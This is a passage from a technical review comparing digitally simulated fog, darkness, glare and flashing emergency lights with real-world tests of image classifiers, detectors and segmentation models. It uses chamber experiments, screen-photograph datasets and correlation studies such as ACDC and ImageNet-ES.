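|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 20 m | 55% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 30 m | 10 m | 37% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10 m | 10 m | 5% | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The contrast column is calculated from Koschmieder's formula. With the dummy 10 metres away, confidence was barely lower at 10-metre visibility than at 30-metre visibility, even though the dummy's contrast was only about a seventh as high. YOLOv3 nearly always failed in Cerema's fog at 10-metre visibility, but many of the pedestrians there were farther away, its boxes had to fit tightly, and it is a much older model. Confidence is the detector's own estimate and doesn't measure how often it misses people or reports people who are not there.

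Testing with a single dummy is a further limitation. The Cerema team repeatedly drew random samples from its 100 pedestrians and recalculated the score for each. With two pedestrians, the score in fog typically varied by about 30 percent of its value. The team needed 15 pedestrians to bring the variation below 10 percent. Official emergency braking tests usually use one certified dummy, so their results may reflect that dummy more than pedestrians in general.

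Droplet size also affects how well a chamber represents natural fog. Two fogs with the same visibility can scatter light differently, so they may blur a picture differently. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) tested the effect of droplet size on lidar in simulation. In strong fog, detection scores were noticeably higher when the fog was modeled from visibility alone than when it was modeled from droplet sizes. In moderate fog, the scores were similar. Lidar measures reflected laser pulses, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to cameras, but the experiment shows that visibility alone doesn't fully describe fog.

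Lighting in the Cerema chamber also differs from that in natural fog. Daylight enters the chamber through the sides of a greenhouse, whereas natural fog receives light from the whole sky. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested cameras in the same chamber with a car's high beams on. Headlights create their own veil of scattered light in fog, so results from such a test are a poor reference for rendered daytime fog.

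These differences matter more when a simulation uses chamber measurements as its target. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* notes that Bijelic and colleagues designed a model of lidar in fog to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre chamber. Such a model can match the chamber measurements perfectly and still be inaccurate for fog on a road.

A fixed roadside camera next to a visibility meter would be a better reference for signs and road markings. It can photograph the same objects in clear air and in natural fog, as the motorway camera in the *SWEET* study did. Traffic would change between pictures, but the signs would stay at known distances. Researchers could render fog onto the clear pictures at the measured visibility and check whether a model misreads the same signs in the rendered fog as in the real fog.

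### What training on rendered fog gained

Many researchers have tested rendered fog indirectly, by training a model on it and checking whether the model then performs better on real foggy pictures. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool started this line of work in 2017 with Foggy Cityscapes, which adds rendered fog to the Cityscapes street scenes.

The researchers rendered each scene at visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres, using the repaired stereo distances described earlier. Fog looked wrong on the many sunny originals because their sharp shadows remained, so they kept only overcast scenes in which the software had taken the airlight from the sky. This left 550 of the 3,475 carefully labelled pictures.

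To test on real fog, Sakaridis and colleagues collected 101 pictures of foggy roads, about half from a phone in and around Zurich and half from the web. They took a segmentation model trained on clear Cityscapes pictures and trained it further on 498 pictures with 300-metre fog. The table shows its mIoU in real fog, in percent. Without fog training, the model scored 34.9. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.

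| How the software filled gaps in the distances | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the nearest known distance | 32.9 | 36.2 |
| Fitted planes, without final smoothing | 33.0 | 36.8 |
| Fitted planes, with final smoothing | 34.4 | 37.8 |

More accurate distances improved the results at both learning rates, which is good evidence that accurate depth makes rendered fog more useful. But the learning rate mattered about twice as much. With a constant rate, even the best rendered fog left the model slightly worse than no fog training. So if training on rendered fog fails, that is weak evidence that the fog is unrealistic.

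The density of the training fog mattered less. The model scored 37.6 after training on fog with 600-metre visibility, 37.8 with 300-metre visibility and 36.1 with 150-metre visibility. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that their real pictures mostly show light or medium fog. This is plausible, but nobody measured the visibility in those pictures, so the experiment can't show that rendered fog with 300-metre visibility resembles real fog with the same visibility.

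A newer model, RefineNet, improved from 44.3 to 46.3 percent with the same 498 pictures. Adding 20,000 more foggy pictures raised the score to 49.7. The added pictures had no detailed human labels, so the researchers used the model's output on the clear version of each picture as the label. Some of the extra gain may come from the additional scenes rather than the fog.

PSPNet scored only 24.0 percent on the same real pictures, although it was among the best models on clear Cityscapes scenes. Kamann and Rother later found that PSPNet also did unusually badly in ImageNet-C fog. Even crude digital fog may therefore have exposed the same weakness as real fog, but this is only a hint because the two tests used separately trained versions of PSPNet.

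After training on 600-metre fog, an object detector's average precision rose from 30.5 to 35.3 percent for cars but stayed at 10.3 percent for people. The test used only 33 real pictures, so a few objects could change the result. On rendered pictures, the segmentation model improved most at distances beyond 50 metres, where fog has the greatest effect. The real pictures had no distance data to confirm this.

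Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, generated the streets as well as the fog by computer, which gave them exact distances with no gaps to fill. Training on 25,000 of these scenes gave better results on real foggy pictures than earlier methods, and combining the scenes with the earlier data could improve the results further.

### Gains that did not carry over

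In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), Mohamed and Huang report less encouraging results. They trained detectors on 270,000 driving pictures from the Waymo Open Dataset, either clear or with rendered fog. In rendered fog, the detectors trained on clear pictures did noticeably worse. They then tested the detectors on 1,140 real foggy pictures collected by Bijelic and colleagues. The table shows mean average precision, the average precision averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

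| Training pictures | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 6.5% |
| Rendered fog, 150 m visibility | 6.3% |
| Rendered fog, 50–300 m visibility | 5.9% |

Fog training helped in rendered fog but not in real fog. All three scores are so low that something besides fog must be lowering them. The real pictures came from a different region and different cameras, and a detector that performs poorly on unfamiliar scenes has little chance of benefiting from fog training. The Zurich tests avoided much of this problem because Cityscapes shows similar European streets.

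Rendered fog was more useful as preparation for training on real fog, but the result again depended on the learning rate. At the default rate, a detector trained first on rendered fog did worse than one trained only on real fog. With a rate ten times higher, it did better by up to 1.2 points. That gain comes from a single training run per setting, so the experiment needs repeating.

Mohamed and Huang also asked 22 people to compare their rendered fog with an earlier version. The participants judged the new fog more realistic in 93 percent of comparisons, but it was no better for training detectors. In *Into the Fog*, people rated uneven fog as more realistic in videos and uniform fog as more realistic in still pictures. Neither preference shows which fog would cause a detector to make the same mistakes it makes in real fog.

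Tests that use only rendered fog can make detection in fog look like a nearly solved problem. In *FogDrive* (2026), a detector trained and tested on clear pictures had a mean average precision of 69.2 percent. Detectors trained and tested on rendered fog scored 69.3 percent in light fog, 71.6 in moderate fog and 64.7 in dense fog. Fog can't have made vehicles easier to detect, so the small rise in moderate fog presumably comes from differences in the training or test pictures. The scores also don't show whether the training would help on a foggy road, because the detectors weren't tested in real fog.

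### Test drives rebuilt in software

A full simulator generates the whole scene as well as the fog. In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) set up a driving scenario on a proving ground and rebuilt it in two simulators. They ran the same production detector on the real and simulated videos for day, night, fog and rain, and compared its scores.

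This tests the complete simulation, including its cars, road surface and camera, so a difference in fog may not come from the simulated fog itself. The daytime drive provides a baseline. If a detector scored 10 points lower in simulation than in the real drive by day, and 25 points lower in fog, the simulated fog would account for about 15 points of the difference. This figure is approximate because errors can interact. For example, fog may hide a badly drawn car in the distance and make the simulator look more accurate than it is.

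Recent chamber work has focused more on comparing sensors. *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation* (2025) tests an ordinary camera and two short-wave infrared cameras in clear weather, in rain and in fog at several visibilities. The European project ROADVIEW collected sensor data at both Cerema and CARISSMA to build better sensor models for simulation. Researchers could also use data like these to check rendered fog, if the data include matching clear pictures and distances.

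### Smoke and dust

None of these experiments compares a model's results in real smoke or dust with its results in simulated smoke or dust. The fog results are a poor substitute because soot absorbs light and dust can tint it. Validating a fog simulation in a chamber therefore gives a developer little reason to trust it for black smoke.

Fadl and colleagues list one source of real dust photographs, DAWN, whose 1,000 traffic pictures include sandstorms, fog, rain and snow. These can show that a detector fails in a sandstorm, but DAWN has no measurements of the weather conditions, so nobody can render a sandstorm of known density to match the pictures. The Ingolstadt hall has no dust, and the infrared study mentions dust as a hazard but tests only rain and fog.

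A paired smoke test would need more measurements than a fog test. Besides visibility, researchers would have to measure the smoke's own brightness and how much light it lets through in each colour channel. Dust behind a vehicle also moves quickly and can cover a sign in one frame and uncover it a moment later, so even a correct average density would not reliably predict which frames a model fails on.

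## Experiments with real lighting, exposure and glare

Light is much easier to control than fog. Researchers can switch a lamp on or off, leave everything else in place and photograph the same scene again. But the camera changes its own settings when the light changes, so the picture depends on both the light and the settings.

### Photographing a screen

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-ES (environment and sensor), a set of 202,000 photographs of a television screen. The researchers displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on the screen in a blacked-out room and photographed each one with a Canon camera. The original labels still applied because the subject of each picture stayed the same.

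The researchers switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied three camera settings: ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal), exposure time and aperture. The test half of the set uses three values of each setting, which makes 27 combinations. They also took five photographs of each picture with automatic exposure.

The exposure times run from 1/1,000 to 1/4 of a second, the ISO from 250 to 16,000 and the aperture from f/16 to f/5. In the same light, the brightest combination gives a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest, so many of the photographs must be almost black or almost white. The average over all 27 combinations is a severe test, but it doesn't estimate how a model would perform with a sensibly set camera.

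The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 11 classifiers. The last column uses the manual setting with the highest accuracy.

| Classifier | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
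| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The two EfficientNet models are almost equally accurate on the original files but differ by 11 points with automatic exposure, so accuracy on clean pictures is a poor predictor of performance here, as it was in digital fog.

Eight of the 11 classifiers did worse with automatic exposure than they did on average across the 27 settings, even though nobody would choose most of those settings. Baek and colleagues argue that automatic exposure is designed for human viewers and doesn't suit models. The black room may also have contributed, because cameras tend to compensate for dark surroundings by brightening the whole picture, which overexposes a bright screen.

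### Digital training that didn't help

The same study tested whether training that helps with digital corruptions also helps with real changes in light and camera settings. The researchers trained ResNet-50 further on several kinds of pictures. Two of the techniques they used, AugMix and DeepAugment, distort the training pictures heavily. Earlier work had found that these techniques improve scores on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of digital corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

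| Edits to the training pictures | Original files | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, plus simple colour edits | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the pictures photographed from the screen | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of the above | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

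AugMix and DeepAugment raised the ImageNet-C score by 5.7 points and lowered the ImageNet-ES score by 1.3. A drop that small could be chance, but the gain on the digital benchmark still brought no improvement on photographs taken with a real camera. Of the three models trained only with digital edits, the one with the best ImageNet-C score did worst on the photographs.

The comparison is a little unfair to ImageNet-C because its score also covers blur, frost and other conditions that the screen photographs don't contain. A score based only on brightness, contrast and noise might have agreed better.

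Another result from the same study seems to contradict this one, though extra training images may explain the difference. A published version of ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4 percent over the 27 settings, compared with 50.2 percent for the plain version, but Baek and colleagues list it as also trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

Training on photographs of the screen raised the ImageNet-ES score by 6.2 points. The training and test photographs show different pictures at different settings, but they were taken with the same camera, in the same room and of the same screen, so part of the gain may come from learning how that screen looks when photographed.

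### A screen is not a scene

A screen emits its own light, so switching on the ceiling lamps changes its appearance much less than it would change a road sign's. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and also that a flat display doesn't reproduce the way light falls on solid objects. They suggest photographing prints or real objects instead.

Also, nothing on the screen moves, so a quarter-second exposure causes no motion blur. Everything on it is at the same distance from the camera, so a wide aperture doesn't blur the background. The sun in a displayed photograph is only as bright as the screen's white, so it can't cause the glare that the real sun would. The experiment therefore physically tests exposure and noise, but it hardly tests difficult lighting.

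In a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the screen with 1,000 A4 prints and used six lighting arrangements. The new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. *Measurement Plasticity*, a 2025 paper on camera settings for vision-language models, describes the prints as a more realistic test of room lighting.

The follow-up mainly proposes Lens, a system that chooses camera settings to suit the model. It photographs the scene at several settings, runs the model on each photograph and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifiers, in percent. Their average on the original files was 90.7%.

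| How the settings were chosen | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| At random | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed setting, the best overall | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| The best setting for each picture, with the answer known | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Automatic exposure did worse than random settings on the screen but better on the prints. So it did poorly in the first study at least partly because the camera was photographing a screen. Baek and colleagues also found that fast shutter speeds suited the models when the camera photographed a screen, but not when it photographed a print of the same picture under the same lamps.

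The last row overstates accuracy because the classifier gets 27 tries at each picture and is counted as right if any of them succeeds. This is probably why the screen score is higher than the score on the original files. Lens is a fairer test because it doesn't use the correct answer. It beat automatic exposure by about 26 points on both sets, but on prints it was only 1.5 points better than one well-chosen fixed setting, and finding that setting required the test results.

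Methods that adjust the model instead of the camera were less reliable. Three of them lowered the accuracy of a small classifier, ResNet-18, from 39.2 percent to between 30.7 and 34.2 percent on the screen, but raised it from 13.1 percent to between 15.8 and 20.0 percent on the prints.

Using Lens on a moving car would be harder. Capturing all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Leaving out the slowest shutter speed cuts this to 0.16 seconds, or about 2 metres, but ResNet-18's accuracy on prints then falls from 34.6 to 25.1 percent. Both times include only the exposures, so a real camera would need longer.

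### Real and digital darkness

The most informative low-light experiment compares real and simulated dark pictures for training. In *Instance Segmentation in the Dark*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied models that find each object and trace its outline. Using a tripod, they photographed 2,230 scenes twice, once with a long exposure and once with an exposure 10 to 100 times shorter. They saved each picture in raw and processed form and labelled 10,504 objects, including cars, bicycles and chairs.

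The digital version starts from the bright, finished pictures. Software reverses the camera's processing to recover approximate raw values, then adds noise using the detailed sensor model by Wei and colleagues described earlier. The table shows the average precision of one model on the real dark raw pictures after different kinds of training.

| Training pictures | Average precision | Gap to real dark pictures |
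|---|---|---|
| Bright finished pictures | 31.6 | 7.4 |
| Converted to approximate raw values | 33.8 | 5.2 |
| Finished pictures with sensor noise | 35.1 | 3.9 |
| Converted, then sensor noise added | 38.0 | 1.0 |
| Real dark raw pictures | 39.0 | – |

The two steps together closed most of the gap, and noise contributed more than conversion. Yoshimura and colleagues also got better results by editing pictures before the camera's processing. The remaining gap depends on the model, and was 1.9 points with a network that Chen and colleagues designed to resist noise.

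Realistic noise could not make up for unfamiliar scenes. The score was only 29.4 when the researchers applied the same two steps to everyday photographs from the COCO collection, which differ from the test scenes in content and camera as well as lighting.

The study also shows why darkening a clean picture is a poor test. A model trained on ordinary COCO photographs scored 19.8 on the dark finished pictures. Brightening the pictures first lowered the score with all five methods tested, to between 14.0 and 19.7, while combining brightening with noise removal raised it to between 21.0 and 26.5. Brightening should have helped if darkness alone had been the problem, so the harm evidently came mostly from noise, which a digitally darkened picture lacks.

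Some of the loss also comes from rounding in 8-bit files. A model trained and tested on finished dark pictures scored 35.5 with 8 bits and 38.7 with 14. The difference was nearly the same for raw pictures, so rounding lowered the score by about 3 points in both formats.

*Multi-Scale Denoising in the Feature Space for Low-Light Instance Segmentation* (2024) also treats noise as the main problem. Its network trains on synthetic dark pictures and suppresses noise internally. The paper reports gains of up to 1.3 points in tests that include real dark pictures.

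Training results don't show how well digitally darkened pictures work as a test. Chen and colleagues warn that scores on synthetic dark pictures can differ severely from scores on real ones, but the table above doesn't measure the difference. Their photographs would make it easy to measure, because the camera didn't move and each long exposure lines up exactly with its short one. A researcher could add digital darkness and noise to the long exposure, run one model on the result and the real short exposure, and count how often it misses the same objects in both. This would measure case agreement as well as level agreement.

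Even these real pictures only approximate night driving. The researchers made them dark by shortening the exposure, so the light still comes from the same directions as in the bright version. They also used a tripod, so the pictures lack the motion blur that a car's camera would record. The experiment provides strong evidence about sensor noise but little about night-time lighting.

### A projected ghost

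The most direct comparison of digital and real glare comes from an attack in *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020). The researchers pointed a projector at a camera from the side, and reflections inside the lens formed ghosts, the bright shapes described earlier. A lamp makes a ghost of one colour, but the projector could put a small picture of a road sign inside it. The researchers then checked whether a classifier trained on eight US signs recognised the projected sign.

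For the digital prediction, they added the sign to the background picture and divided by the brightest value. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended label when the background was a blackboard.

| Projector's distance | Projected pixels in the ghost | Digital prediction | Real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 98% | 41% |
| 2 m | 16 × 16 | 98% | 36% |
| 3 m | 8 × 8 | 80% | 34% |
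| 4 m | 4 × 4 | 36% | 15% |
| 5 m | 2 × 2 | 14% | 10% |

Simple addition predicted more than twice the real success rate at distances up to 4 metres. The close match at 5 metres means little, because with eight possible labels, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about 12 percent of the time.

When the researchers projected one sign over a different, real sign, the digital simulation predicted a 95 percent success rate at 1 metre, but the real rate was 33 percent. The attack succeeded only if the classifier read the projected sign as intended, so distorted colours and blur made it fail. The same distortions might still hide a real sign from the classifier, so gaps like this don't show that digital glare generally exaggerates the danger.

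Man and colleagues traced part of the difference to automatic exposure. As they turned up the projector, the ghost got brighter, but a piece of white paper elsewhere in the picture got darker. They found that the camera multiplied the brightness of the scene by

γ = E / (E + L)

where E is the ordinary light in the room and L is the projector's light at the camera. When L equals E, the scene drops to half its normal brightness. When L is three times E, it drops to a quarter. Since the camera dims the ghost by the same factor, tripling the projector's light from the first case to the second makes the ghost only 1.5 times as bright. Relative to the scene, however, the ghost is three times as strong.

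The researchers' improved camera model includes this dimming and a colour correction fitted to 100 measured colours, but not the blur. Attacks using patterns computed with this model succeeded up to 100 percent of the time, depending on the distance. The researchers also optimised the patterns to fool the classifier, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of the improved model.

### One scene, many possible pictures

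The formula for γ applies to the researchers' camera and its way of setting exposure. Another camera might measure light only in the middle of the frame, so a lamp at the edge would not affect its exposure. *Robust Glare Detection* (2021), which introduces a set of pictures for detecting glare, notes that the appearance of glare varies with the camera, shutter speed and exposure level. The strength of the light alone therefore doesn't determine how the picture will look.

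Two pictures of the same scene can be equally bright but differ in noise and motion blur, so a model might fail on a small sign in only one of them. For example, one camera might use an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second at ISO 16,000, and another about 1/16 of a second at ISO 250. The second collects 64 times as much light and amplifies it 64 times less, so the brightness is the same. But the first picture has a signal-to-noise ratio about eight times lower, if shot noise dominates, and the second has 64 times as much motion blur.

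Someone who edits a finished daytime photograph to look dark has to guess which of these the camera would have produced. The guess matters because automatic exposure can hide a change in the light or create a new problem. In the screen experiment, switching the room lamps changed accuracy by 2 to 4 points with automatic exposure, but by as much as 18 points at some fixed settings.

A better approximation would start with the light in the scene, including parts too bright for an ordinary photograph to capture, and run the camera's exposure program on it. If that program is secret, a developer can at least record the exposure time and ISO that the real camera chooses in similar conditions and use those values to simulate noise and blur.

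### Sun and street lamps

Photographs taken by drivers capture the camera's real response to the sun, but they lack matching pictures without glare. For *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) collected 2,157 pictures of US road signs in strong sun glare from 33 dashcam videos. Standard detectors averaged 19.4 percent on these pictures, and training on pictures with glare raised the average to 42.3 percent. The score is mean average precision over a range of requirements for how tightly a predicted box must fit the sign.

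The low first score may reflect the detectors' unfamiliarity with the dashcams and roads as well as the glare, and the 23-point gain may include some learning about the cameras. Footage of the same signs a few seconds before or after the glare, where it exists, would help separate the effect of glare from that of unfamiliar cameras and roads. A researcher could also test digital glare by adding it to the clear frames and comparing it with the real glare in the others.

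Papers on removing flare also show its effect on detectors, but only in selected examples. In pictures from Qu and colleagues, flare makes a detector miss bicycles and motorcycles or label a bicycle as a motorcycle. Zhou and colleagues show reflections that a detector labels as a car and a traffic light. A test that counts only missed objects would overlook these false detections. The expanded version of *Flare7K* warns that software that estimates distance from two cameras may mistake flare for a nearby obstacle.

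The examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. They also rely on comparing pictures before and after flare removal, and removal software can change more than the flare.

### Flashing lights

The flashing lights of emergency vehicles cause glare that a single picture can't represent. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, to film parked cars with flashing lights on the roof. They ran four public detectors on the footage but had no access to the detectors inside the commercial systems, so the results apply to footage from real cameras but don't show how those systems would react.

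In one test, a Tesla camera filmed a white car for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In a pair of example frames, one detector's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

The researchers then used a light sensor to show that the detectors' confidence varied with the lamp's brightness. Both the brightness and the confidence of all four detectors had a strong rhythm of about 1.3 cycles per second, which was absent when the lights were off. This match is better evidence that the lamp caused the changes than a lower average score would be, because few other things in the scene could repeat at exactly that rate.

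The colour and pattern of the lights mattered too. Faster R-CNN rarely lost much confidence with blue lights, but with red and blue lights its confidence was below 0.4 in about a fifth of the frames. Darkness made the problem worse. In a series of videos filmed from 5 metres away as evening fell, the lowest confidence was 0.95 in daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

Feldman and colleagues used digital flashing lights only to train detectors, not to predict these failures. They added lights to 27,500 night-time driving pictures in two ways. In the first, a script drew red or blue light from random noise at a random place in the picture. In the second, CycleGAN, which earlier researchers used to generate lens dirt, learned the appearance of the lights from real footage. The table shows the average confidence on real videos from YouTube.

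| Detector | No extra training | Trained on drawn lights | Trained on generated lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Training on digital lights helped one detector a lot, helped another slightly and harmed the third. The crudely drawn lights did at least as well as the generated ones each time. But the extra training also included tens of thousands of ordinary daytime driving pictures, and the study has no comparison with detectors trained on driving pictures without added lights. A detector's confidence can also rise for everything, including its mistakes, so higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

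The study also tested four existing flare removers, trained mostly on digitally added flare. All four lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence on the real videos, from 0.63 to between 0.44 and 0.59. For YOLOv3, three of them changed average confidence by no more than 0.01, and the fourth cut it from 0.50 to 0.30. Digital flare used to train software to restore attractive pictures therefore may not help detection under flashing lights.

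### Failures that come in runs

A digital test on single pictures could get the share of failures right and still be wrong about when they happen. Suppose a detector misses a car in 20 percent of frames in a 30-frame-per-second video. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in any given five consecutive frames is about 0.03 percent. If the misses follow a lamp that flashes 1.3 times per second, the detector could lose the car for about five consecutive frames during every flash.

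This matters because driving systems often use a tracker, software that links detections from one frame to the next and can bridge short gaps. Feldman and colleagues tested three trackers on one of their videos, and none made up for the lost detections. A test that adds random flare to separate frames would probably make the same trackers look better than they are, because scattered single misses are easy to bridge.

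The camera's exposure control also reacts late, as it does at the end of a tunnel. If it takes half a second to adjust, it will still be adjusting to one flash when the lamp goes dark. The screen and print experiments couldn't capture this, because they recorded only separate still photographs.

A digital video could imitate flashing lights more faithfully if a recording from a light sensor, such as the one in the *PaniCar* study, set the strength of the flare in each frame. The software would also have to carry the exposure setting over from one frame to the next. Researchers could then check whether a detector loses the car at the same points in the flash cycle as in the real footage.

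## Comparisons across many models: do digital scores predict real ones?

Most of the physical experiments above tested only a few models each, too few to show whether a digital test ranks models correctly. Larger studies test dozens of models but have less control over the scene. They score each model on digitally corrupted pictures and on photographs taken in real bad weather, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. This comparison can test ranking agreement but not level or case agreement.

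### Four thousand pictures of bad weather

Real photographs take more work to produce than digital approximations. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) present 4,006 labelled pictures of Swiss roads, with about 1,000 each for fog, rain, snow and night. They recorded each condition separately, so the set has no pictures of wet nights, and they kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They also drove each route in clear daylight and used GPS to match every picture to a clear one.

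Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the bad-weather picture, then used the clear picture and the original video to label what the weather hid. This took 3.3 hours per picture, or about 13,000 hours in total, which explains why a digital substitute is appealing.

The table shows the mIoU, in percent, of five models trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes.

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
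|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |

HRNet scores 80.4 percent on Cityscapes itself, so its score fell by 42 points in fog and 60 at night. Some of that loss probably comes from the different camera and roads. The camera was also behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night.

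DeepLabv2 came last of the five models in fog and first at night, so no single digital score could rank them correctly for both conditions.

### Fifteen corruptions and four real conditions

Agnihotri and colleagues tested segmentation models on ACDC and on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) trained on Cityscapes, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

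| Digital test | Real test | Correlation | Shared variance | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

Shared variance is the square of the correlation, r. It is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight line through the digital scores accounts for. The last column estimates the probability that the digital test would put two randomly chosen models in the same order as the real test, which would be 1/2 for guessing. If the two scores jointly follow a bell curve, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

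Digital fog scores therefore predict real ones little better than chance. Even if the 26 models were unrelated, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 26 include six sizes of SegFormer and five of InternImage, and models from the same family tend to behave alike.

Surprisingly, digital frost tracks real fog better than digital fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a model may process a half-transparent layer of frost much as it does fog. Another possible explanation is that frost is harsher, and a harsher corruption may separate robust models from fragile ones whatever it looks like. In Kamann and Rother's tests, frost cut DeepLabv3+ to 20 percent, while digital fog left it at 64 percent.

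Correlating scores on every digital corruption with scores in every real condition would help distinguish these explanations. If scores on digital frost predicted scores at night and in rain as well as they predict scores in fog, frost's resemblance to fog would not explain the correlation.

The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness operation makes pictures lighter. It shows that this operation is a poor approximation of night, but it isn't evidence against darkening pictures digitally and adding realistic sensor noise.

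### How much the average can support

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that digital corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers therefore don't need to photograph bad weather. They add that individual corruptions, such as fog and brightness, are not always reliable.

The first part of the conclusion is reasonable for a rough comparison. A developer with 20 candidate models and no pictures of bad weather can quickly discard the weakest using the average, which ranks about three in four pairs of models correctly. The result also holds for two accuracy measures other than mIoU, which gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. Each model's worst score over the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than the average did.

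The correlation of 0.759 doesn't show that real pictures are unnecessary. This study mixes old and new models, which makes a high correlation easier to get, whereas developers usually choose between good models with similar scores. If a developer's candidates had digital scores spread half as widely, with the same scatter around the fitted line, the correlation would fall to 0.50 and the digital test would order only about 67 percent of pairs correctly.

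The single severity level is another limitation, and Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that other levels would be worth testing. They also plan to add lens aberrations and corruptions that depend on distance.

The real and digital pictures come from different cameras and roads, which may make the digital corruptions look like worse approximations than they are. A model might do badly on ACDC because of the Swiss roads or the GoPro camera rather than the fog. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding digital fog to ACDC's own clear pictures and comparing models' scores on them with their scores on the matching foggy pictures. Traffic would differ and the views would not line up exactly, but road signs and buildings would appear in both, so the comparison could also provide a rough test of case agreement.

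The available scores suggest that digital fog is much too mild. Kamann and Rother's DeepLabv3+ scored 64 percent in digital fog, while the version tested on ACDC scored 46 percent in real fog. The model versions and the roads both differ, so the 18-point gap is only a rough indication.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, repeats the comparison with ACDC and refers readers to the earlier study for details, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also tests 61 object detectors, but only on digital corruptions. Detectors that did well on flat corruptions also tended to do well on average on distance-based ones, but that average hid the detectors' almost complete failure in distance-based fog.

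### The dispute over ImageNet

A model that recognises objects better in clear weather will usually recognise them better in bad weather too. A digital score can therefore correlate with a real one just because both reflect each model's general quality. If so, the developer could skip corrupting the pictures and use the clean score.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, made this point with 204 classifiers. They defined a model's effective robustness as

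ρ = (accuracy on the changed pictures) − β(accuracy on the standard pictures)

Here β is the accuracy we would expect on the changed pictures from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. For example, if ordinary models that score 80 percent on standard pictures score 68 percent on the changed ones, a model that scores 80 percent and 71 percent has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

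They then asked whether models with high effective robustness on digital corruptions also had it on ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among models with a robustness technique or extra training data, the correlation was only 0.24, so the two measures shared about 6 percent of their variance. For ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

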